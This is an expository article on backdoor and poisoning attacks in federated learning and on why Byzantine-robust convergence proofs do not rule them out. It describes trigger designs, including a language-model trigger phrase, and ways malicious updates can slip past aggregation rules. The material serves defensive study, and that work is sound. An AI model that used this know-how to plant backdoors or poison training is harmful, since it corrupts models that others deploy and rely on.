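# Provable defences against backdoors in collaborative and federated training, and why Byzantine-tolerant convergence guarantees do not cover them

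## Collaborative training, Byzantine participants and backdoors

In collaborative training, several parties train one machine-learning model together, each contributing data, computing power or both. A keyboard app, for instance, can learn from what millions of people type without anyone copying their messages to a central store. But every party influences the model, including any that want to corrupt it. Since 2017, researchers have published training algorithms with proofs that training still converges despite a limited number of malicious participants. Converging means, roughly, that training settles on a model with low average error on the honest participants' data. Such a model can still contain a backdoor, which is behaviour that an attacker planted during training and that appears only on inputs the attacker chose. Qiao, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *On Provable Backdoor Defense in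 Collaborative Learning*, described provable defence against backdoors as largely unsolved.

### One round of federated averaging

The standard scheme for joint training is federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced for models that learn from data on phones. A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, written $w$. A loss function measures how wrong the model's predictions are, and training means changing $w$ so that the loss falls. Suppose $n$ participants (papers also say clients, users, workers or sources) take part, participant $i$ holds $m_i$ examples, and $F_i(w)$ is the average loss on those examples. With $M = \sum_i m_i$, the goal is to minimise

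$$F(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{m_i}{M}\, F_i(w).$$

A round starts when the server sends the current model $w_t$ to a random selection of participants. Each of them trains it on its own examples by stochastic gradient descent: it takes a small batch $b$, computes the gradient of the loss (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and steps the other way, $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. After a few passes over its data participant $i$ has its own model $w^i_{t+1}$, and it sends back either that model or, equivalently, the update $u_i = w^i_{t+1} - w_t$. The server then averages, giving more weight to participants with more data:

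$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_i \frac{m_i}{M}\, u_i,$$

where the sum and $M$ now cover only the participants in that round.

For example, three participants with 100, 300 and 600 examples might train a model with a single parameter, currently 1.00. Local training changes the parameter to 1.60, 1.20 and 0.90 respectively, so their updates are +0.60, +0.20 and −0.10. The server weights each update by the participant's share of the examples and adds them, which gives 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.20 − 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06, so the new shared parameter is 1.06. A real model has millions of parameters, and the server does the same sum for each.

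If every participant takes one step, using all its data as one batch, then averaging the models is the same as averaging the gradients and taking one step along the average. Much of the theory on malicious participants uses this simpler version, so its theorems are about gradients, whereas participants in a deployed system would send the result of many local steps.

The aggregation rule is the function that combines many updates into one. Here it is a weighted average, and most defences against malicious participants start by replacing it.

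### Who holds the data

Joint training is older than federated learning, and whether a theorem applies depends on which kind of training it assumes. In a datacentre, the operator has all the data and distributes it among the machines. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, note that the operator can shuffle and balance the data at will, and that any machine can read any part of it. The operator could also give the same batch to two machines and compare their results. Because every machine draws from the same pool, honest machines should send similar gradients. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, assume that the honest machines' gradients are independent draws from one distribution whose mean is the true gradient.

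In federated learning, participants keep the examples they produce, and the server never sees them. In some multi-source schemes the owners do upload examples to a central trainer, but each example still comes from one party and nobody has an original to check it against. The datacentre assumptions then fail. McMahan and colleagues point out that if the examples were distributed among participants at random, each $F_i$ would equal $F$ on average, whereas with real users $F_i$ can be an arbitrarily bad approximation to $F$. Data that vary between participants in this way are called heterogeneous, or non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). An odd-looking update may therefore come from an attacker or from an honest person who types in an unusual way.

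Avent and colleagues distinguish two forms of federated learning. The "cross-silo" form typically has 2 to 100 organisations, which take part in most rounds. In the "cross-device" form, the server picks 50 to 5,000 devices per round from a population of a million or more. A malicious hospital in a federation of ten is a tenth of the federation in every round, but a malicious phone among a hundred million will probably never be selected more than once.

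Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, is the best-documented large deployment. Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Synthetic and federated*, report that all the production language models Gboard trains on user data use federated learning with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit how much a model can reveal about any one person. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, report that for a Japanese model, the older system ran 3,000 rounds over 38 days with 8.5 million devices, while its successor gathered 17.8 million uploads in about six days. They also cite federations of hospitals that train on medical records and of banks that train fraud detectors.

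### Byzantine participants and two ways to poison

"Byzantine" is a term from distributed computing for a component that may do anything. Blanchard and colleagues consider $n$ participants, of whom up to $f$ are Byzantine. They assume the worst case, in which the Byzantine participants know the aggregation rule, see the honest vectors before choosing their own, and coordinate. The definition does not depend on motive, so it also covers a stalled machine or a corrupted disk.

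If the participant with 100 examples in the example above is Byzantine, it can set the shared parameter to 5.00 even though its weight is only 0.1. The other two updates cancel (0.06 − 0.06), so it solves 0.1 × $u$ = 4.00 and sends $u$ = 40. Blanchard and colleagues prove that under any linear combination with non-zero weights, a single Byzantine participant can force any result it likes. An update of 40 is easy to spot beside updates of 0.2 and −0.1, so the attacks that matter later use updates that look ordinary.

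An attacker can poison either the data or the model. In data poisoning, it corrupts its training examples, for instance by changing their labels, and then trains as the protocol prescribes. In model poisoning, it directly sends a manipulated update, which need not come from training on any data. Model poisoning is at least as strong, since an attacker can always compute and send the update that poisoned data would have produced. Avent and colleagues conjecture that it is strictly stronger but knew of no formal proof. Data poisoning may still be easier to mount on a large scale, because it requires only influence over what a device records, while model poisoning requires control of the device's software.

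*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) sets out a threat model for federated learning similar to those in many later papers. The attacker fully controls one or a few participants, including their data, training procedure and submitted weights, and can change all of these from round to round. It does not control the server's aggregation or the honest participants. A classic data poisoner, by contrast, only corrupts some share of a common dataset. The federated attacker may also be able to increase the number of participants it controls, since one powerful computer can pose as many phones, as *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) notes.

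Privacy measures complicate the defence. Under secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, the server learns the sum of the updates and nothing about any single one, so it cannot look for the 40 among the small numbers. Google's older system used secure aggregation. In the newer one, Daly and colleagues report, phones upload encrypted training data instead of updates, and protected server hardware, which will run only programs published in advance, decrypts the data and does the training. They built it for privacy and efficiency, but it also changes the threat model. A phone that computes no update has no update to falsify, which leaves data poisoning. The operator, for its part, cannot read the uploads to look for poisoned examples. (Strictly, this no longer fits the usual definition of federated learning, in which data never leave the device. The Google team now defines the term by privacy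 principles instead.)

### Backdoors and their triggers

A Byzantine participant is defined by what it can do, whereas a backdoor is defined by what the attacker wants. An attacker who only wants to wreck the model can degrade its performance, but everyone will notice. Someone planting a backdoor wants the model to work well so that people deploy it.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) defined a backdoor in the form that later work follows. Let $P(x) = 1$ if input $x$ contains the trigger, the pattern or property that activates the backdoor, and $P(x) = 0$ otherwise. The backdoored model must reach the accuracy its user demands on ordinary validation data. Whenever $P(x) = 1$, it must output a label $l(x)$ chosen by the attacker and different from the one an honestly trained model would give.

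Their simplest trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner of an image of a handwritten digit, a spot that is dark in every clean image. They added triggered copies with false labels to the training set and tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. On clean digits, the error rate rose by at most 0.17 percentage points over an honest model, and for some pairings it fell. On triggered digits, the model failed to assign the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time. They then backdoored a detector of American traffic signs, using a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for the honest detector, and it classified 90.3% of stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs. A real Post-it on a stop sign near their office had the same effect. In all these experiments the attacker did all the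 training, which makes the attack much easier than when the attacker's contribution is averaged with those of honest participants.

A trigger can also be a naturally occurring feature of the input. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call backdoors with such triggers semantic backdoors. Their standard example is an image classifier that labels green cars as birds but classifies other cars correctly. They also used cars with racing stripes and cars in front of vertically striped walls as triggers. In a next-word prediction model, the trigger was the sentence opening "pasta from Astoria is", and the word the attacker wanted predicted was "delicious". Other triggers are artificial and invisible to people. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) covers several of these, including the Wasserstein backdoor, in which a second model generates the trigger and training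 keeps the victim model's internal representations of triggered inputs close to those of natural inputs.

Qiao and colleagues call the backdoor a hybrid of a training-stage attack and an inference-stage attack (inference is the use of a finished model). Sabotage of convergence ends with training, while an adversarial example, an input with small changes that fool an honestly trained model, needs no access to training. A backdoor requires both a response planted during training and an input that later triggers it. If the trigger is a sticker, the attacker must also get it into an input, but if the trigger is a green car, anyone who photographs one can set off the backdoor unknowingly.

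That difference has led to some disagreement about how much pixel triggers matter. Bagdasaryan and colleagues consider them strictly weaker than adversarial examples, because the attacker must tamper with both training and inference to achieve what tampering at inference alone would. Gu and colleagues had already argued that the attacker is free to choose an inconspicuous trigger, and that backdoors would remain possible even if adversarial examples were eliminated, because neural networks are meant to respond to particular properties of their inputs. Their argument seems stronger where a defender has already hardened the model against small changes to its inputs.

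### Why test accuracy does not show a backdoor

Let $q$ be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger. Then

$$\text{test accuracy} = (1-q)\,A_{\text{clean}} + q\,A_{\text{triggered}},$$

where the two terms are the accuracies on inputs without and with the trigger. For an artificial pattern that only the attacker knows, $q = 0$, and the test contains no information about the backdoor at all. For a natural property $q$ is small. The image collection that Bagdasaryan and colleagues used contains 30 green cars. If all 30 were in a test set of 10,000 images and the model got every one wrong, accuracy would drop by 0.3 percentage points, which is hard to tell from the variation between two honest training runs. Asking each participant to test the model on its own data does not help much, because the honest ones mostly lack triggered examples as well.

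Researchers who know the trigger can measure its effect directly with the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. This rate can be above zero even when an attack fails. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues used data poisoning alone to try to plant a pixel trigger that would make the model answer "bird", the rate stayed at 10% because a tenth of the images were birds. The test may also use few distinct inputs. For each of their semantic triggers, the same team held out three photographs and tested on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of them. A high rate for the green-car trigger is therefore good evidence about those three cars but weaker evidence about green cars in general.

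### What a guarantee can be about

A proof can cover every attack within some limit, while a measured success rate holds only for the attack tested. Proofs in this field bound different quantities, however. In the table, $w$ is the model that training would have produced without malicious participants, $w'$ is the model it produced with them, and $F_H$ is the honest loss, the average training loss over the honest participants' data.

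| Guarantee | What it bounds | Typical statement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | The honest loss, or its gradient | $\lVert \nabla F_H(w') \rVert \le \varepsilon$ | Outputs on inputs unlike the honest data |
| Parameter closeness | The distance between attacked and clean model | $\lVert w' - w \rVert \le \rho$ | Whether a label changes within that distance |
| Prediction certificate | The output on one input $x$ | $w'$ and $w$ give $x$ the same label | Other inputs, and whether the label is right |

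In support of the last row, Cao and colleagues argue that Byzantine-tolerant methods can limit how far malicious participants move the parameters but cannot ensure that the predicted label for a given test input stays the same, and a user of the model depends on that label.

A certificate is a proof that the prediction on a given input would be the same without the malicious participants, provided the attack stays within a stated limit, such as "at most $f$ participants". It covers the input as received, including any trigger. If a photograph of a stop sign with a yellow square has a certificate for $f = 10$, ten or fewer malicious participants cannot have planted the model's response to it. The certificate does not rule out that the square would confuse a model trained without them.

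A certified prediction can still be wrong. A program that answers "bird" to everything earns a certificate on every input against any number of attackers. Papers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that are both correctly classified and certified at a stated attack size. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and 700 of those are certified against ten malicious participants but only 450 against twenty. Its certified accuracy is 70% at $f$ = 10 and 45% at $f$ = 20. The figure means little without its $f$. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack, since the 200 images that are correctly classified but uncertified at $f$ = 10 may also be safe, even though this has not been proved.

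## What Byzantine-tolerant convergence theorems guarantee

A single Byzantine participant can set any weighted average to whatever value it chooses, so a rule that tolerates attackers must be non-linear. Past some point, making an update more extreme must have no further effect. The proofs for such rules first bound how far the rule's output can be from the honest average in one round. They then apply that bound over all rounds to limit the size of the honest loss's gradient at the end of training.

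### Five aggregation rules

Suppose seven participants, two of them Byzantine, train a model with one parameter. The honest updates are 0.00, 0.10, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.85, which average 0.30. The 0.85 comes from someone with unusual data. The two Byzantine participants each send 40, so the plain average of all seven updates is 11.64.

Blanchard and colleagues point out that picking the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others works against one attacker but not against two. One attacker sends 40 and the other sends 6.92, the average of all seven updates, including itself. The average always minimises the sum of squared distances, so the server picks 6.92.

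Their own rule, Krum, ignores distant updates. The server scores each update by summing its squared distances to the $n-f-2$ closest other updates, then outputs the update with the lowest score. Here $n-f-2 = 3$, and with both attackers back at 40, the update 0.10 scores 0.10² + 0.15² + 0.20² = 0.0725. The updates 0.25, 0.30 and 0.00 score 0.0875, 0.1325 and 0.1625, while 0.85 scores 1.225 and each 40 scores about 3,100. Krum outputs 0.10 and discards the other four honest updates. A variant called Multi-Krum averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores instead.

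Krum can still select a Byzantine update, but only if it is close to honest ones. The selected update's score is no higher than any honest update's. Some of an honest update's $n-f-2$ neighbours may be Byzantine, but there are $n-f-1$ other honest updates, so at least one of them is at least as far away as every neighbour. Distances between honest updates therefore bound every term in the honest score. This in turn bounds the selected update's distance from the honest group. The proof needs $n > 2f+2$. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) lowers this to $n > 2f$ by counting one more neighbour. On the seven numbers above, that version picks 0.30.

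The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter separately and needs $n > 2f$. For the seven numbers, the median is 0.30, and it stays between 0.10 and 0.30 whatever the two attackers send.

The trimmed mean also works parameter by parameter and needs $n > 2f$. It drops the $f$ largest and the $f$ smallest values and averages the rest. Here it drops both 40s along with 0.00 and 0.10, and the average of 0.25, 0.30 and 0.85 is 0.467. If the attackers had sent −40 instead, the result would have been 0.117. They can move the result anywhere between those two values but no farther, so the damage they can do depends on how much the honest participants' values differ.

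Aggregating each parameter separately can produce a vector unlike any of the updates. For example, the coordinate-wise median of (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) is (0, 0, 0). The geometric median avoids this by treating each update as a whole. It is the point with the smallest sum of distances to all updates, which here is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). Because the distances are not squared, an update of 4,000 shifts the result no more than an update of 40 would. With a single parameter, the geometric median is the ordinary median, and it also needs $n > 2f$.

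El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault introduced Bulyan in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018), after finding a weakness in rules that compare whole vectors. In a model with millions of parameters, an attacker can put a large error into one parameter without moving the update unusually far from the other updates. Bulyan runs a rule such as Krum repeatedly to select $n-2f$ updates, then averages the $n-4f$ selected values nearest the median for each parameter. It needs $n \ge 4f+3$, which means at least eleven participants for two attackers, so it cannot run on the seven numbers here.

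### Distance from the honest average

For some years each rule came with its own definition of robustness, which made the theorems hard to compare. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, proposed a definition that covers most of them. An aggregation rule $A$ is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for any updates $u_1,\dots,u_n$ and every set $S$ of $n-f$ participants,

$$\lVert A(u_1,\dots,u_n)-\bar u_S\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert u_i-\bar u_S\rVert^2 ,$$

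where $\bar u_S$ is the average of the updates in $S$. The right-hand side is $\kappa$ times the variance of those updates. The inequality must hold for every possible $S$ because the server does not know which participants are honest.

In the example, the honest updates have a variance of 0.087. The trimmed mean missed the honest average by 0.167, so its squared error was about a third of the variance. For $n=7$ and $f=2$, the proof guarantees only that the squared error is at most $\kappa = 6.67$ times the variance.

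No rule can have a $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$. To see why, suppose five of seven participants send 0 and two send 1. If the two sending 1 are the attackers, the honest variance is zero, and the rule must output exactly 0. But the server would receive the same seven numbers if both attackers were among those sending 0. The honest average would then be 0.4 and the honest variance 0.24, so an output of 0 would have a squared error of 0.16. This is two thirds of the variance, which equals $f/(n-2f)$ for $n=7$ and $f=2$.

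The table shows the best bounds, evaluated for a hundred participants. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave the bounds for Krum and Multi-Krum, along with the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust in this sense, although practitioners had long preferred it to Krum. The other bounds come from Allouah and colleagues.

| Rule | Upper bound on $\kappa$ | $n=100$, $f=1$ | $n=100$, $f=10$ |
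|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | $(\sqrt2+1)^2\,\frac{n-f}{n-2f}$ | 5.89 | 6.56 |
| Geometric or coordinate-wise median | $4\left(\frac{n-f}{n-2f}\right)^2$ | 4.08 | 5.06 |
| Multi-Krum with $m=n-f$ | $\frac{\left(\sqrt{n-2f}+\sqrt{2f}+f/\sqrt{n-f}\right)^2}{n-2f}$ | 1.33 | 2.62 |
| Trimmed mean | $\frac{6f(n-f)}{(n-2f)^2}$ | 0.06 | 0.84 |
| Lower limit for any rule | $\frac{f}{n-2f}$ | 0.01 | 0.13 |

Only the trimmed mean has a bound that shrinks towards zero as attackers become rare. Better analysis will not change this for Krum, because Bareilles and colleagues show that its $\kappa$ is at least 0.98 with one attacker in a hundred. This is expected because Krum outputs one participant's update, and a single update typically differs from the average by about one standard deviation even when nobody is attacking.

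### The convergence theorem and its floor

The convergence theorem of Allouah and colleagues covers non-convex losses, which include those of neural networks. It assumes that the gradient of the loss changes smoothly: moving the model by some distance changes the gradient by at most $L$ times that distance. It also assumes a limit $G^2$ on heterogeneity. Writing $H$ for the set of honest participants, at every model $w$,

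$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in H}\lVert\nabla F_i(w)-\nabla F_H(w)\rVert^2\le G^2 .$$

In each round every honest participant sends the gradient over all its data, and the server aggregates with an $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule and takes a step of size $1/L$. After $T$ rounds it outputs the model $\hat w$ at which the aggregated gradient was smallest. Then

$$\lVert\nabla F_H(\hat w)\rVert^2\;\le\;4\kappa G^2+\frac{4L\,\bigl(F_H(w_0)-F^*\bigr)}{T}.$$

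The left-hand side is the squared steepness of the honest loss at the final model. If it is zero, the model is at a flat spot, which may be a good minimum, a poor local minimum or a saddle point. Theorems about ordinary training also guarantee only flat spots, because finding the best minimum of a non-convex loss is computationally intractable in general. On the right, $F_H(w_0)$ is the honest loss at the start and $F^*$ is the lowest value it can take. The second term therefore reflects how far the loss could fall from its starting value, and doubling the number of rounds halves it.

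The first term does not contain $T$, so further training does not reduce it. If all honest participants have the same gradients, then $G = 0$ and the term is zero for any rule with a finite $\kappa$. Otherwise, the bound cannot fall below this term, which is proportional to $(f/n)\,G^2$ when the rule's $\kappa$ is proportional to $f/n$. Allouah and colleagues take a matching lower bound from Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2022): if an algorithm guarantees a squared gradient of at most $\varepsilon$ for all losses satisfying these assumptions, then $\varepsilon$ must be at least some constant times $(f/n)\,G^2$.

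Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, prove a lower bound with a construction that shows why it holds. Suppose seven participants train a single parameter $w$. Two honest participants have loss $c\,(w+1)^2$, which is lowest at $w=-1$. The other five have loss $c\,w^2$, which is lowest at $w=0$. Two of those five are Byzantine but follow the protocol. The average loss of the five honest participants is lowest at $w=-0.4$. But the server receives five identical gradients and two that differ from them, which is also what it could receive if those two came from attackers. A rule that tolerates two attackers must therefore output the gradient on which the five agree. If the step size is small enough for training to converge, it converges to $w=0$, where the squared gradient of the honest loss is $\tfrac23 G^2$. Tolerating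 attackers can thus make the model fit honest participants with unusual data less well, even when the attackers follow the protocol.

The medians and Krum do not reach the optimal order by themselves, because their $\kappa$ stays above a constant however few attackers there are. Allouah and colleagues repair this with nearest-neighbour mixing. Before aggregating, the server replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates nearest to it, itself included. A rule with coefficient $\kappa$ then has a new coefficient of at most

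$$\kappa' = \frac{8f}{n-f}\,(\kappa+1).$$

For Krum with one attacker in a hundred, mixing lowers $\kappa$ from 6.06 to 0.57 under their slightly looser bound. With ten attackers in a hundred, $\kappa$ rises from 6.75 to 6.89, so the bound shows no benefit from mixing.

Mixing helped far more than that in their experiments. They trained a classifier of handwritten digits with 17 participants, four of them Byzantine, on very unevenly divided data and under five attacks. The worst accuracy over the five attacks was 10.2% for Krum, no better than guessing, and 70.1% for Krum with mixing. For the trimmed mean, whose $\kappa$ already had the optimal order, mixing raised the worst accuracy from 27.5% to 79.0%. Plain averaging without attackers reached 98.0%, so even the best combination lost 19 points under its worst attack, although each figure is the highest accuracy reached at any point in training.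 These results also show that the worst-case $\kappa$ is a poor guide to which rule will do better in practice.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proposed an earlier remedy, bucketing, in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2022). The server sorts the updates into random groups, averages each group and applies a robust rule to the averages. Averaging makes the honest inputs more alike in expectation, but an unlucky grouping can leave them as far apart as before. In the digit experiment, the worst accuracies with bucketing were between 36% and 43%.

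Two further theorems cover more realistic training. Participants normally compute gradients on small random batches, and the resulting noise makes malicious gradients harder to detect. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) studied momentum as a remedy. Each participant sends a running average of its gradients, $m_t=\beta m_{t-1}+(1-\beta)g_t$, so that the noise of single batches partly cancels. With momentum, Allouah and colleagues get a floor of $36\kappa G^2$ plus terms that shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt T$. This bound holds only on average over the random batches and the random choice of the final model, so a particular run can do worse. Chen and colleagues analyse federated averaging, in which participants take several local steps per round, and get a floor of $90\kappa G^2$ plus terms that shrink as $T^{-2/3}$.

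### Bias that grows with the number of parameters

The original analysis of Krum assumes no heterogeneity, but batch noise still limits how small a gradient it can guarantee. If each of the model's $d$ parameters has gradient noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, Blanchard and colleagues show that training reaches a region where the gradient is no larger than $\eta(n,f)\,\sqrt d\,\sigma$. The factor $\eta(n,f)$ is about 7.3 for $n=7$ participants and $f=2$ attackers. With a million parameters, $\sqrt d$ is 1,000, so the guarantee no longer applies once the gradient falls below about $7{,}300\sigma$. Larger batches reduce $\sigma$, but only by the square root of the increase in batch size.

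The coefficient in the $(f,\kappa)$ definition no longer contains $d$, but the error bound still depends on $d$ through the variance, which is summed over all $d$ parameters. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter measure, the largest variance of the honest updates along any single direction, written $\lVert\Sigma\rVert_2$. The summed variance can be up to $d$ times as large, so a rule with coefficient $\kappa$ may be off by as much as $\sqrt{\kappa d}$ times $\sqrt{\lVert\Sigma\rVert_2}$.

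For example, suppose the honest updates to a million parameters vary independently, each with standard deviation σ, and an attacker shifts every parameter by half of σ. The shift is too small to notice in any single parameter, but it moves the whole update by 500σ in a direction along which honest updates vary by only about σ. A rule that checked that direction would detect the attacker at once. The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean don't check it, because they process each parameter separately. Lee and colleagues list both, along with the geometric median, among the rules whose error on this measure grows as $\sqrt d$.

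Filtering algorithms find the direction in which the updates vary most, remove updates at random with a probability that rises with their distance from the centre along that direction, and repeat. This makes the error independent of $d$. But the earlier versions take time proportional to at least $d^2$, which is too slow for a large network, and they need a threshold that the trainer must estimate from clean gradients. RandEigen, an algorithm by Lee and colleagues, avoids both problems. It first projects the updates at random onto a number of dimensions proportional to $\log d$, which roughly preserves the distances between them, and then looks for the direction of greatest variance in that smaller space. It stops when the greatest variance no longer changes from one pass to the next, so it needs no threshold. Its running time is proportional to $nd$ up to logarithmic factors, which is called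 quasi-linear because just reading the updates takes time $nd$. Lee and colleagues measured it as about 15 times faster than the older filter at 1,000 dimensions and over 300 times faster at about 9,000.

Earlier implementations handled large models by splitting each update into chunks of 1,000 parameters and filtering each chunk separately, so the guarantee no longer holds. HiDRA, an attack designed against those filters, exploits this. With a fifth of the participants malicious, it reduced a digit classifier's accuracy to about 10% under both older filters, compared with 93.4% under RandEigen.

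The theorem behind RandEigen bounds the expected error by $\beta\sqrt{\lVert\Sigma\rVert_2}$ with $\beta=\sqrt{20}\,(2n/f+2)$, provided that at most a twelfth of the participants are malicious and the honest updates have no extreme outliers. The medians and the trimmed mean need only an honest majority. The constant $\beta$ is also large, at 116 when a twelfth of participants are malicious and about 900 when one in a hundred is. It grows as attackers become rarer, which is presumably an artefact of the proof. The new bound is still much better for networks of ordinary size, because the older bounds grow with $\sqrt d$, which exceeds 116 once a model has more than about 13,500 parameters. This comparison ignores the constants in the older bounds.

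### Misjudging the number of attackers

Krum, the trimmed mean and mixing all need a value for $f$, which the server rarely knows. Chen and colleagues study what happens when the server sets a tolerance of $\hat f$ but the true number is $f$.

If $\hat f$ is too low, there may be no guarantee at all. With $\hat f = 1$, the trimmed mean of the seven numbers above drops 0.00 and one of the two 40s, and the rest average 8.3. The attackers can make this average as large as they like. Chen and colleagues prove that for every $\hat f<f$, some rule that tolerates $\hat f$ attackers lets training diverge on some set of well-behaved losses. This does not mean that every rule can fail this way, since the two medians do not use $\hat f$.

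If $\hat f$ is too high, training still converges, but to a worse floor. The best possible $\kappa$ is then proportional to

$$\frac{\hat f}{n-f-\hat f},$$

with upper and lower bounds that differ only by a constant factor. For 16 participants and no attackers, this expression rises from 0.07 at $\hat f=1$ to 0.78 at $\hat f=7$. The server pays for its caution because a rule that would ignore seven attackers will also ignore up to seven honest participants who happen to differ from the rest.

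The experiment used 16 participants, a standard image-classification task (CIFAR-10) and the trimmed mean. The attackers sent only random noise, which is a weak attack.

| True $f$ | Tolerance $\hat f$ | Accuracy, very uneven data | Accuracy, nearly even data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 65.6% | 80.2% |
| 0 | 7 | 43.4% | 77.9% |
| 4 | 3 | 11.5% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 4 | 54.6% | 75.8% |
| 4 | 7 | 43.7% | 74.0% |

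Underestimating by one participant ruined the results in both columns. Overestimating did little harm when participants had similar data but a great deal when they did not, which is consistent with a floor proportional to $G^2$. It therefore seems clearly better to overestimate when participants have similar data, but with very uneven data an error in either direction does serious harm.

### Learning from whole datasets

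Another line of theory does not model gradients or training rounds. A PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning guarantee means that, with high probability over the training data, the learned classifier's error on fresh examples is close to the lowest achievable. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov et al., 2020) extends this to data from several sources. Each participant contributes a dataset. Honest participants all draw theirs from the same distribution $D$, and the attacker may replace the datasets of a fixed minority.

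Their main result is that the learner can come arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error as the datasets grow. This is impossible if the attacker may corrupt a fixed share of the examples in one pooled dataset. It is possible here because large honest datasets from one distribution look alike, so the learner can detect a dataset that differs from the majority. The result therefore depends on homogeneous data, much as the gradient theorems need $G=0$ to eliminate their error floor.

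They also prove lower bounds, and one of those proofs uses a rare input. Suppose an input $x_2$ has probability $4\varepsilon$ under $D$, and two candidate labelling rules disagree only there. If the attacker can hide the evidence about $x_2$, the learner's answer does not depend on which rule is true. Its average errors under the two rules add up to $4\varepsilon$, so at least one of them is $2\varepsilon$ or more. Error here is $\Pr_{x\sim D}[h(x)\neq y(x)]$, where $h$ is the learned classifier and $y(x)$ the true label, so a wrong answer on an input counts only in proportion to how often that input appears in honest data.

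### The quantity each theorem bounds

Every quantity in the table below is a distance between vectors or an average over honest data, and none is the model's output on an input with a trigger. One row uses the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the gradient can be small only where the loss is close to its minimum. Without such a condition, a bound on the gradient does not bound the loss.

| Theorem | Quantity it bounds | Main conditions |
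|---|---|---|
| Krum, one round (Blanchard and colleagues) | The angle between the expected output and the true gradient | $n>2f+2$, identically distributed honest gradients, noise small relative to the gradient |
| $(f,\kappa)$-robustness (Allouah and colleagues) | The squared distance between one round's output and the honest average | $n>2f$ |
| Convergence with full gradients (Allouah and colleagues) | $\lVert\nabla F_H(\hat w)\rVert^2$ at the final model | Smooth loss, heterogeneity at most $G^2$ |
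| Convergence with momentum (Allouah and colleagues) | The expected value of $\lVert\nabla F_H(\hat w)\rVert^2$ | The same, with bounded batch noise |
| Federated averaging (Chen and colleagues) | $\lVert\nabla F_H(w_t)\rVert^2$ averaged over rounds | Smooth losses, heterogeneity at most $G^2$, $\hat f\ge f$ |
| Federated averaging, second theorem (Chen and colleagues) | The honest loss above its minimum, $F_H(w_T)-F^*$ | The same, with the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition |
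| RandEigen (Lee and colleagues) | The expected distance between one round's output and the honest average | $f/n\le 1/12$, no extreme honest outliers |
| Multi-source PAC learning (Konstantinov and colleagues) | The probability of error on a fresh example from $D$ | Honest majority, one distribution for all honest data |

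## Why a model that has converged can still contain a backdoor

A model can contain a backdoor and still satisfy every convergence theorem in the previous section. The theorems bound the honest loss, which is hardly affected by inputs that honest participants never see. Many different models have almost the same honest loss, and some of them contain a backdoor. Attackers can steer training towards one of these because robust aggregation rules still let them add a small bias in every round, which builds up wherever the honest loss is nearly flat. Differences between honest participants' data also help attackers, because a malicious update can look like one from an honest participant with unusual data.

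### Inputs that honest participants never see

A backdoor can barely change the honest loss $F_H$, just as it can barely change test accuracy, because few of the examples contain the trigger. If a share $q$ of the honest training examples contains the trigger, and a backdoor raises the loss on each of them by at most $C$, then $F_H$ rises by at most $qC$. With 30 green cars among 50,000 training images, $F_H$ rises by at most about 0.003, even if the classifier gives the correct label a probability of just under 1% on all 30 (a loss of about 5).

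For an artificial trigger, $q = 0$, so neither the honest loss nor its gradient depends on the model's answers to triggered inputs. If a backdoored model has the lowest possible honest loss, the gradient of that loss is exactly zero, which is the best result a convergence theorem can guarantee.

Qiao and colleagues describe planting a backdoor as multitask learning. The main task is to classify ordinary inputs correctly, and the side task is to produce the output the attacker chose when the trigger appears. A model that has converged has learned the main task, but it can also have learned the side task.

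### Many models with the same honest loss

This requires a model that can do the main task and the backdoor task at once. Suppose a classifier labels each input by the sign of $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and $x_2 = 0$ in all honest data. The weights (1, 0) and (1, −5) then give the same label to every honest input. For the input (2, 0), the sum is 2 with either set of weights. If an attacker changes the input to (2, 1), the sum is still 2 with the first weights but −3 with the second, so the second classifier's label flips.

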